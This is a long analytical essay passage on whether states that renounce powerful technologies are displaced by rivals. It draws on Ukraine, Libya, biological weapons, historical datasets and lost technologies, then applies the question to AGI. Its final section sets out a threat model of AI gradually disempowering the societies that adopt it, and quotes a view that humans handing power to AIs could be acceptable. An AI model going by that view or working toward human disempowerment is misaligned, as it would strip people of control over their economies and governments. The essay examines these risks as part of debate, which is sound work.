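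Ukrainians still disagree about the decision. Yuri Kostenko, a former environment and nuclear safety minister who led the pro-nuclear group in parliament in the 1990s, told LB.ua in June 2026 that the war would not have begun if Ukraine had kept its weapons. General Nazarov told Ukrinform, the state news agency, in November 2026 that keeping the arsenal had been possible strategically but not economically, and recalled strong pressure from the United States and Europe to get rid of it.

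Most foreign specialists are still not convinced that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. AFSA's *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?* found in 2022 that most of them thought the Budapest Memorandum had been worth trying. They disagree about its value. In the 2025 forum, the historian Robin Möser called it a profoundly useless document. Budjeryn thinks the Western signatories should have emphasized it more and presented their military aid after 2014 as keeping a promise.

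The Ukrainian government has concentrated on getting a stronger security commitment. In October 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was negotiating American guarantees modelled on NATO's mutual defence clause, and that Congress must approve them. 24hod.sk's *Nie ďalšie Budapeštianske memorandum. Kyjev žiada bezpečnostné záruky od USA* (2026) reports that he explicitly contrasted them with the Budapest Memorandum. The Greek news site enikos.gr reported that a month later he had still seen no written commitments. He warned that unless Ukraine joined NATO, it would have to maintain an army of a million at very high cost. Mearsheimer had likewise argued in 1993 that conventional defence would be much more expensive than nuclear deterrence.

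Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026), an opinion piece from late November, reports that President Donald Trump had said he did not want to discuss security guarantees until there was a peace deal. Russia was demanding the rest of the Donbas, a permanent ban on NATO membership and a limit on the size of Ukraine's army. If Ukraine accepted these demands, it would lose more land and much of its freedom to set policy, and would be less able to resist another attack.

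### Libya

Libya is the other case that governments cite as a warning. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed with the United States and Britain to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and Western countries lifted sanctions and restored relations. When Libyans rose against him in 2011, NATO aircraft intervened under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians and helped the rebels win. Rebel fighters killed him that October. North Korea's government said at the time that the West had tricked Libya into disarming before attacking it.

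Gaddafi never had a nuclear weapon to give up. Libya had bought equipment from a smuggling network but assembled little of it, and was years away from a bomb. It probably could not have built one by 2011, especially under sanctions. A bomb might have deterred NATO's air campaign, but it would not have prevented the uprising.

The campaign removed Libya's ruler but did not make the country a colony, a distinction that gives other rulers little comfort. The civil wars that followed let foreign powers interfere heavily. The Khaleej Times article says that some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT after the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and that a Ukrainian settlement without guarantees would give them their best argument since Libya.

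### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without a matching commitment from the Soviet Union, its strongest rival. It had run a biological weapons programme since the Second World War. On 25 November, President Richard Nixon announced that it would destroy its stocks and restrict its research to defence.

Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were of much military use, because their effects were slow and unpredictable and disease could spread to friendly troops and civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to keep the means to retaliate in kind, but Nixon saw no need for it. According to his speechwriter William Safire, he said privately that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons. Britain had already ended its offensive programme in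 the 1950s, when it was building a nuclear arsenal.

The United States also had a selfish reason to discourage biological weapons. It had the most expensive weapons in the world, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly have helped poorer states threaten it. By renouncing biological weapons, it gave up a capability it hardly needed and made it easier to ask other states to do the same.

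### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Unlike the NPT, it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any action against itself.

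The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory but could not prove it.

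Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. American officials still say they believe Russia has an offensive programme. An attempt to add inspections to the convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought the measures would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets.

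The lack of inspections also meant that the United States could not prove it was complying. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to America in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Soviet leaders might have continued their program even with inspections, but they would not have had that excuse.

### Why the cheating did not lead to displacement

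The United States went without biological weapons for more than two decades while its main rival, the Soviet Union, secretly built the largest programme in history. The United States lost no land, self-government or freedom of policy as a result, and the Soviet Union itself collapsed. Three of the four premises of the displacement argument held reasonably well. The rival kept the weapon, could reach the United States with it and was hostile, and the Americans could not have caught up in time with a programme they did not know about.

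The United States had a substitute for the power that biological weapons would have added, contrary to the premise that a state giving up a weapon has none. It could retaliate against a biological attack with nuclear weapons, which were as terrible as any biological weapon. A biological stockpile would have added little to that threat and would not have protected anyone from infection. Defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows, was more useful for protection.

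The secrecy that cheating required also made the weapons less valuable. A government can't use a weapon to frighten its rivals into concessions while denying that the weapon exists. The Soviet programme could have mattered in a war and killed enormous numbers of people, but it gave Soviet diplomats nothing to bargain with in peacetime.

These reasons apply much less to nuclear weapons, for which the United States had no substitute. No American president has offered to give them up while Russia keeps its own. A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would also have had more to fear from Soviet biological weapons in 1980. The largest group of people the Soviet programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens living downwind of the laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

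## What large samples of societies and technologies show

People remember Mexico, Tokugawa Japan and the Moriori because their stories are dramatic, so these cases may be a poor guide to what usually happens. Researchers who code hundreds of societies by the same rules have less freedom to pick the ones that suit an argument. Two studies from 2021 take this approach, one for weapons before the Industrial Revolution and one for mainly civilian technologies since 1820. Other researchers have listed technologies that people declined to pursue. Their lists are more relevant to abandonment, but they worked much less systematically.

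### Weapons over nearly 10,000 years

In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues used Seshat, a databank of coded historical and archaeological evidence. They chose 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across, and identified the societies that held each area at every century mark. This gave them 373 independent political units, from single villages to empires. They coded 46 yes-or-no variables for the military technologies each unit used on a significant scale, and combined the answers into one score. The score covered metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications.

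They then looked for conditions in one century that predicted a higher score in the next. One candidate was world population. The economist Michael Kremer and others had proposed that technology grows according to

d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*,

where *T* is the level of technology, *N* is the number of people in the world and *k* is a constant. More people means more potential inventors, and more existing technology gives them more to build on. If the model is right, doubling the population doubles the percentage rate at which technology improves.

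The table shows how many standard deviations the score changed a century after each condition rose by one standard deviation.

| Condition | Change in the military score |
|---|---|
| iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| world population | 0.039 |
| a language related to those of well-armed societies | 0.037 |
| closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia | 0.027 |
| farm yields | 0.020, but not in every check |
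| size of the society | no consistent effect |
| sophistication of its government, money and records | no consistent effect |

The effects look small because most of a society's score carried over from the century before. When Turchin and colleagues left out past scores and the language measure, the four other conditions that had an effect accounted for 72% of the variation in scores. Because iron and horses also count towards the score, the researchers repeated the analysis with a score that excluded metals and animals, and got much the same result.

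Large, well-organised societies tended to have better weapons at any given time, but their size and organisation did not predict how much their weapons would improve afterwards. The networks of trade and rivalry around them seem to have mattered more. Arabia, for example, had fairly small societies in the early first millennium, but around 300 CE it adopted many of the weapons used elsewhere in Eurasia as trade tied it to the Persian and Roman empires. Turchin and colleagues suggest that iron and mounted archery gave their users such an advantage that neighbours had to copy them or find a defence. Dafoe expected to see this kind of selection over long periods and large areas.

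The method has a serious weakness as evidence about displacement, because it tracks places rather than peoples. The Basin of Mexico, one of the 35 areas, would score higher in 1600 than in 1500 because it had gained steel, horses and guns. Its score would have risen just as much if the Aztecs had bought these things and kept their empire. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish societies that adopted new weapons from those taken over by a better-armed neighbour. Their results support the view that places converge on stronger weapons, but they can't be used to estimate how many of the societies there survived.

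They also had no direct measure of how much war each society faced. Closeness to the Silk Routes could have helped by bringing new ideas as well as new enemies. Yes-or-no coding at intervals of a century also misses a good deal. For example, the Kansai region, which includes the gunmaking town of Sakai, is in the sample, but the coding can't show that Japan made fewer guns and stopped improving them.

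### Rivalry and adoption since 1820

The pressure to adopt new technology also varies over time. Many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. To explain this, Milner and Solstad (2021) argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that established industries usually persuade governments to obstruct technologies that would ruin them, but that a government overrides these industries when it fears that falling behind will leave it open to attack or coercion.

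Milner and Solstad tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how much each technology's use per person grew each year. They dropped technologies once they became outdated, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not seem technologically backward.

They measured the concentration of power from each state's average share of the world's population, city-dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. If *π* stands for each state's share and there are *n* states, concentration is

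√[(Σ*π*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)].

The result is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. If one of four states had 70% of the power and the other three had 10% each, it would be 0.6. The real figure stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A fall in concentration from 0.28 to 0.24, about one standard deviation, was associated with a rise in the yearly growth of a technology's use from 4.26% to 5.6%, which shortens the doubling time from 16 or 17 years to 12 or 13. This effect was larger than those of war, civil war or a comparable change towards democracy. It grew by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad excluded televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign threat.

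To study timing, Milner and Solstad used Granger tests, which check whether adding the past values of one series predicts another series better than that series' own past alone. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way around. Milner and Solstad caution that this shows an order in time and does not prove a cause.

Sweden's railways illustrate how fear of war can lead a state to adopt a technology. Parliament refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways, and private schemes failed in the 1840s. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War, which broke out in October 1853, alarmed Swedish politicians even though Sweden was not under attack, and parliament soon agreed to fund main lines. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. It was already well known that trains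 could carry troops, so a new discovery can't explain the change of mind. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

The main analysis has more than 82,000 observations, but it provides less evidence than that number suggests because all countries share the same figure for the concentration of power in any one year. A worldwide version with only 188 yearly observations still showed a strong link, and concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation. In the country-level analysis, the whole model accounted for only about 9%. Concentration may help explain worldwide waves of adoption, but it can't explain why one country adopted the tractor before another.

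Milner and Solstad found faster adoption under rivalry, but they did not record whether slow adopters lost land, self-government or freedom of policy. Governments may have overestimated the consequences of falling behind, or they may have adopted just enough to avoid them. The findings support the premise that rivals will keep using a technology, at least when power is widely spread, but they don't show how dangerous it is to do without it.

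A weak state may be no safer when power is concentrated. In Milner and Solstad's model, a state loses 1 if it loses a dispute and a further *c* if it fights. It therefore fights only if its chance of winning is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.2, a state with a 15% chance of winning gives in without a fight and still loses 1. A period with few wars may be one in which weak states concede whatever strong ones demand. A society that had fallen far behind could then lose much of its control over its own policy without appearing in any list of wars.

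### Lists of technologies that people declined

Maas's survey in Verfassungsblog drew on a larger project, which he said in online comments had about 160 candidate cases. He called the list preliminary, with many cases still needing further analysis, and described its ratings of the strength of restraint as subjective.

His published examples include a bomb that Edward Teller, a designer of the American hydrogen bomb, planned but nobody built. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States abandoned Project Westford, a plan to secure its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. Verfassungsblog also lists a Tokugawa firearms ban lasting 250 years, but Perrin's critics have shown that the Japanese kept many of their guns. Because this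 is one of the most famous cases on the list and it is doubtful, the obscure ones need checking too.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is a shorter list, last updated in October 2023. Its main part covers technologies that people had a strong incentive to pursue but didn't pursue because of ethical concerns or risks to others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger had studied three of these cases in detail.

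| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | scientists and environmental groups opposed even experiments |
| nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | local opposition grew into national movements |
| vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic | ethics boards expected blame for harm but little credit for benefits |

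These values are very rough. A companion essay, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, estimates that avoiding nuclear power costs some countries as much as tens of billions of dollars a year. The list also names about a dozen plausible cases that AI Impacts had not investigated, including airships, fracking, genetically modified crops and nuclear explosions for construction.

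### What made restraint likelier

Maas thinks actors found it easier to hold back on their own when a technology needed long and uncertain development, with no profitable uses along the way. Restraint was also easier if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. A government can cancel a project like Teller's bomb with one decision, but would find it harder to stop thousands of firms that are already making money from a new machine.

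AI Impacts puts more weight on social norms, especially when enforceable rules back them. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would risk a fine and its standing among doctors. Scientists can have great influence before an industry exists. Few researchers published on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within about two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

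Accidents and scandals also shape opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and critics of deliberate infection cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. AI Impacts is unsure how much such events cause opposition and how much they give existing opponents a good argument.

Restraint can make a technology less attractive. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protests began to slow construction around 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition prevents experiments that might show that it is.

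In most of these cases, the society that held back faced little pressure. AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own examples concerns who could have captured the value. If one country had cooled the planet, its rivals would have benefited too, so abstaining did not put anyone behind. Nuclear power is a closer test, because Italy banned it while France built many plants. Italy may have lost some relative economic weight because its electricity was more expensive, but France is an ally with no wish to conquer it.

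### Whether the technologies were worth having

Many of the technologies on these lists may have been unattractive. Gietelink Oldenziel raised this objection in comments on Maas's essay, asking whether developers had given up each technology for cultural and political reasons or because it was worse than the alternatives. Maas had suggested that American buyers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century because they saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel thought weak batteries were a much likelier reason, and cited a graph showing that the energy batteries store had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

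He is probably right about the car. Touring requires range, so even the cultural explanation depends partly on the battery. Stronger demand might have led to better batteries sooner, but the technical gap was very large.

Maas had partly anticipated the objection. He accepts that governments dropped some technologies because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He attributes other cases to political instability, bureaucratic infighting or diplomatic haggling, and a few to real concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public opinion. He also warns that people who learn that a state turned down a promising weapon tend to assume in hindsight that the weapon could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

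This answer holds for some of the cases, but it is unclear how many. To find out, someone would have to establish what the decision-makers in all 160 believed at the time. Displacement requires an even stricter test. A case is relevant only if the technology added real power, a hostile rival kept it, and the abstainer had neither a substitute nor a protector. Teller's bomb fails this test because the United States already had hydrogen bombs big enough to destroy any city. "Death dust" fails too, because all three countries that had considered it gave it up. The 160 cases are better evidence that people can decline a technology than that they can safely do so while a rival keeps it.

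### Forgotten inventions and vanished societies

The lists and the historical samples also depend on which records survive. Dangerous new weapons and failed treaties are well known, but plans for machines that nobody built end up in footnotes or secret files. Maas therefore thinks historians underestimate how often people have held back from building a technology. Many of these forgotten decisions presumably did no harm to the people who made them, since a disaster would have drawn attention.

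Destroyed societies distort the record in the opposite direction, because a people that gave up its weapons and then lost its land may leave nobody to explain what happened. We know about Nunuku's law because some Moriori survived and recited their history. If other peoples made the same choice and left no survivors, they are missing from the evidence, which makes giving up weapons look safer than it was.

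A hypothetical example shows how much the two effects can mislead. Suppose 100 societies gave up a powerful technology and rivals displaced 30 of them.

| Records that survive | Displaced societies on record | Undisplaced societies on record | Apparent share displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| a third of the displaced, all the rest | 10 | 70 | 13% |
| all the displaced, a fifth of the rest | 30 | 14 | 68% |
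| a third of the displaced, a fifth of the rest | 10 | 14 | 42% |

Nobody knows the real proportions, so historians can't simply correct for them. The loss of whole societies is probably the larger problem when studying ancient and isolated peoples. Cancelled and secret projects probably matter more for the twentieth century, because few modern states have vanished without leaving archives.

In *No True Scotland*, his 2026 essay on criticalmaas, Maas gives examples of how much can disappear. The Kushan empire built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet high near modern Peshawar in the second century, but lightning repeatedly set them on fire and they eventually burned down. Maas also quotes an account of the Spanish voyage down the Amazon in 1540–41. A priest on board described large wooden cities, but readers dismissed his story. By the time Europeans sailed the length of the river again a century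 later, disease had killed as many as 95% of the people. Archaeologists have found evidence of these societies only in the past forty years or so.

The essay is mainly about which societies should count as evidence on the history of technology. Maas rejects five ways of narrowing the field:

- Counting only societies with famous monuments, roads and armies makes it circular to claim that all civilisations develop such things.
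- Counting only those that left lasting art favours people who built in stone.
- Counting only those that treated people well would exclude many inventive but oppressive states.
- Counting only those that outlasted their rivals brings in survivorship bias.
- Counting only those that contributed to the Industrial Revolution is little help while historians disagree about its causes.

He would include a wide range of societies and then judge how informative each one is. He accepts that recent and similar societies may be more informative.

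The rule about outlasting rivals would be the worst of the five for studying displacement, because it removes the societies that lost. Turchin and colleagues came close to following Maas's broad rule by including villages and chiefdoms alongside empires. But a broad rule doesn't recover lost records, or make a small island community as informative about a modern state as another modern state would be.

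### Whether a lost technology can come back

The displacement argument assumes that a society that abstains from a technology can't recover it in time. In *Technically Lost* (2026), Maas reviews dozens of supposedly lost technologies and finds that people later recovered, matched or surpassed nearly all of them. His exceptions include the Electronium, an early electronic machine for composing music, and a technique for petrifying corpses. He cautions that nobody can count technologies whose existence people have forgotten.

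Recovery has often been slow, though. The historian Beatrice Heuser, whom he quotes, found that until the late eighteenth century people repeatedly forgot military inventions and rediscovered them only centuries later. Gunsmiths invented breech-loading rifles separately in the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, before armies widely adopted them in the nineteenth. Eventual reinvention would not have helped a society that needed such a weapon during one of these gaps.

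Modern states can lose manufacturing knowledge surprisingly quickly. In the late 1980s, American nuclear weapons engineers forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret warhead material, and had to work out the process again in the early 2000s. NASA kept all its design documents for the F-1 engine, which powered the Moon rockets, but engineers still had to redesign almost all of it in 2013. Workers had built each engine by hand and never written down many of its quirks, and suppliers no longer made some of the parts. Maas estimates that such practical knowledge can fade within little more than a decade of production stopping.

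A state that wants to be able to restart therefore needs more than drawings. At a 5% yearly gain, the rival in the earlier illustration took 23 years to become three times as powerful. A state that closed its factories could lose its practical skills in about half that time and then have to rebuild them under threat. A rival's success can make rebuilding easier because it proves that the technology works. Maas notes that Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb gained a good deal of momentum from the American test of 1952.

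## Whether the argument carries over to advanced AI

Companies and governments are spending heavily to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any work a person can. A country that stayed out would be giving up a technology its rivals intend to keep. Its fate would depend on how large an advantage AI gives, how soon, and whether the country could still catch up or stop the leader. Unlike the musket, AI might harm the people who adopt it as badly as the people who don't.

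### The claim that abstainers fall far behind

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the boldest case that nobody can opt out. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley, and write that "any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind". They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because they wrote the essay for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable" by applying for jobs at the company.

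Barnett and his co-founders rely mostly on evidence about invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for two rival inventors of the telephone filed papers on the same day in 1876. Aztec Mexico and Spain, though isolated from each other, both developed irrigation, bureaucracies and professional armies. They accept that governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and their main example is nuclear weapons.

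Nuclear weapons support only part of the claim. Some powerful states kept them, but most governments that considered building the bomb gave up, and many of those now rely on an ally's arsenal. If AI followed the same pattern, a few countries would build it and many others would live under their protection. The evidence from invention also concerns when a technology first appears, not what happens to a country that declines it. The Aztecs and the Spanish had a good deal in common after 10,000 years apart, but only the Spanish had steel when they met.

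The essay gives no figure for how quickly an abstainer would fall behind. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, has modelled a milder case in which poorer countries start using AI productively a fixed number of years after the leaders. The same delay leaves them further behind when growth is fast, because the leaders' incomes rise more in the meantime. In the central scenario, average incomes in the developing world end up at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

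If two countries follow the same path and incomes grow by 2% a year, the later one has to be about 81 years behind to have a fifth of the leader's income. At 20% a year, nine years is enough. The later country would lose relative economic weight, but its living standards wouldn't necessarily fall, and it might still be much richer than it is today.

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* goes further and warns that countries without their own frontier AI, the most advanced kind, may permanently lose their economic and political leverage, and with it their freedom to set policy. But the argument assumes that AI will come to dominate business and statecraft and that American developers will take most of the gains, so a reader who doubts either assumption has little reason to accept the conclusion.

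### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains in more detail how a lead in AI might become permanent. Tom Davidson, who wrote it, asks whether one country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would attack it first, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

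If all economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson thinks AGI would break this pattern because a country could use its output to make more workers, in the form of chips and robots, which would then produce more output. He illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader starts with an output of 60 and grows at 3% a year, while everyone else together starts with 40 and grows at 2%.

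| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 25 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader takes 25 years to become three times as large as everyone else, but only five more to become six times as large and less than two more to become twelve times as large. Unlike in the earlier timing formula, the pace keeps rising, so a country that waits for clear evidence of danger may have almost no time left to respond. But the equation can't hold for long, since it implies infinite output shortly after year 33. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

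Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. A share of one quarter can't rise eightfold, so the comparison presumably applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

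No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leading country might accept this if its economy could recover within a few years or even weeks. It could instead withdraw from trade gradually.

Davidson takes the objection that technology spreads more seriously. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting foreign inventions, and the Chinese developer of the AI model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If American AI companies competed to advise German manufacturers, for example, the resulting robots would be in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks it could succeed only with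 a large, well-coordinated effort, most likely by a group of allies extending their current export controls on AI chips.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled ahead of the rest. It proposes to establish American dominance partly by exporting AI, which might make other countries dependent on American suppliers. But the exports would also help those countries grow, which is the opposite of what Davidson's scenario requires.

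Secrets might become easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying will decline sharply once AIs do the sensitive work, because no humans will know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. In a discussion of Mechanize's essay, another commenter pointed out that China exported silk for centuries while keeping the production method from the West, which suggests that a technological leader can stop its technology from spreading. AI is probably harder to protect, because rivals can train their own models on a commercial model's answers to its customers.

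RAND, an American research organisation, describes the same disagreement. Some people expect rivals to imitate AGI and erode an early lead, while others think a leader could entrench its position for good. One way to do this would be to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leader doesn't do this, Davidson expects its progress to slow as it approaches the limits of technology, which would let the others catch up.

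These arguments are less reassuring for a country that refuses AI altogether than for one that is merely behind, because the spread of technology helps only countries willing to use it. The spread does make it easier for an abstainer to reverse course, since it could buy or copy much of what it needed, as Meiji Japan did with rifles. The worst case for an abstainer is therefore a leader that grows very fast and keeps its technology to itself. Davidson thinks this is possible but is unsure whether any country would make the effort.

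### How soon AI would change military power

A country may have longer to respond if AI takes decades to change warfare. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and require changes in other technologies before they bring large benefits. Its main case is electricity. People in the 1890s predicted electric rays of destruction, but armies and navies mostly used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and the control of guns. The first practical dynamo dates from 1866, yet even the leading militaries did not widely adopt the important applications until just before the First World War, and radar came only in the 1940s.

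Organisations caused part of the delay. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s and suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s.

That would give an abstainer several decades, but according to the same study, a late starter can find it hard to catch up. Before 1914, Russia had good submarines and advanced electric mines, and its army sponsored research and trained scientists. But it had few civilian electrical engineers and relied on foreign suppliers for parts such as high-voltage transformers, while British forces could draw on a much stronger electrical industry. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army had almost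 no means of sending secure messages, so the Germans learned its marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

A state can build or buy a submarine without changing the rest of its economy, but it would struggle to run AI across its armed forces without a large civilian workforce that knows how to use it. This is a problem for any plan to give up AI in civilian life and keep it for defence. Because AI depends on this workforce, Ding and Dafoe think it could reinforce the advantage of countries that are already strong. Dafoe's view that competition forces societies to adopt powerful technologies is compatible with slow adoption at first.

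Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case and note that, unlike electricity, AI can act on its own. People took decades to rewire factories and train electricians, but capable AI could do some of the equivalent work itself, and software can be copied in minutes. Some military uses, such as cyberattacks, also need little new machinery. The 2050s are therefore better treated as a slow scenario than as a forecast, and a government that relied on having until then would be taking a large risk. The delay in adopting radio is still good evidence that armed forces can be slow to use existing technology.

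### Steering and coordination

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, denies that the choice is between full automation and falling behind. In *Technocalvinism*, he argues that people can change which technologies come first. In reply to Mechanize's example of the Aztecs, he notes that they put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. He also objects that Mechanize's theory can't be proved wrong, because the company's founders can always say that a technology people declined was not decisive.

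Drago's main example is renewable energy. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal, but it became competitive after governments subsidised it and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply. Drago wants the same for AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. He suggests personal AIs trained on what one person knows, specialised systems for science, and models that small businesses can run on their own machines. His company is working on personal AIs, so he has a commercial interest.

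Drago is proposing what the displacement argument would call a substitute. Renewable energy is a good precedent for making a substitute cheaper, but solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so a country loses little by switching once the costs are similar. A country that kept people in every job, by contrast, would lose ground if fully automated rivals worked much faster. Drago grants that his kind of AI may not stay competitive at every task and that he can't guarantee success. He is more convincing about the order in which technologies are developed, because defensive software, for example, could reduce the harm from offensive software developed even a few years later.

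In a LessWrong post, Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, objects more broadly that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. He concedes that humanity is not well coordinated now, but he thinks it is moving in that direction. A civilisation that could act deliberately, he argues, could choose among technologies. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless.

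Kulveit hopes that coordination will improve fast enough but gives little evidence that it will. Past coordination on weapons has a mixed record. One commenter on his post noted that the world has fewer nuclear weapons than at the Cold War peak and has avoided using them. But the strongest states still keep theirs, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention for two decades. Still, Mechanize's founders have not shown that coordination is impossible, and their essay doesn't discuss whether AI could help governments monitor an agreement.

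Even someone who accepts that full automation is inevitable can care when and how it happens. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, uses the end of the British empire as an example. Britain was probably going to lose India, Canada and Australia eventually, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A delay of one generation, which Mechanize's founders treat as unimportant in the case of cloning, could be enough time to make AI much safer.

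### Adopters who lose control

AI might gradually take over the societies that adopt it, which muskets could not do to the Māori tribes that bought them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden rebellion by machines. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. In the US, workers receive around 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States also depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers.

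If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer employees, and people would have less money to spend and less power to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the trend harder to reverse. At first people might grow richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. Later they might be unable to afford land or energy that AI systems could use more profitably.

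Kulveit and his co-authors agree with Mechanize's founders about the pressure to adopt AI. They expect companies that insist on close human oversight to become uncompetitive, and they write that people who resist will eventually lose out to people who don't. The two groups disagree largely about whether the result would be bad. In reply to Kulveit's post, Barnett distinguished AIs seizing power violently, which he opposes, from people handing it over through legal and economic means, which he thinks would probably be good or at least morally neutral. He expects people to live on investments, welfare payments and charity. But Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett gave a two-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 100 years.

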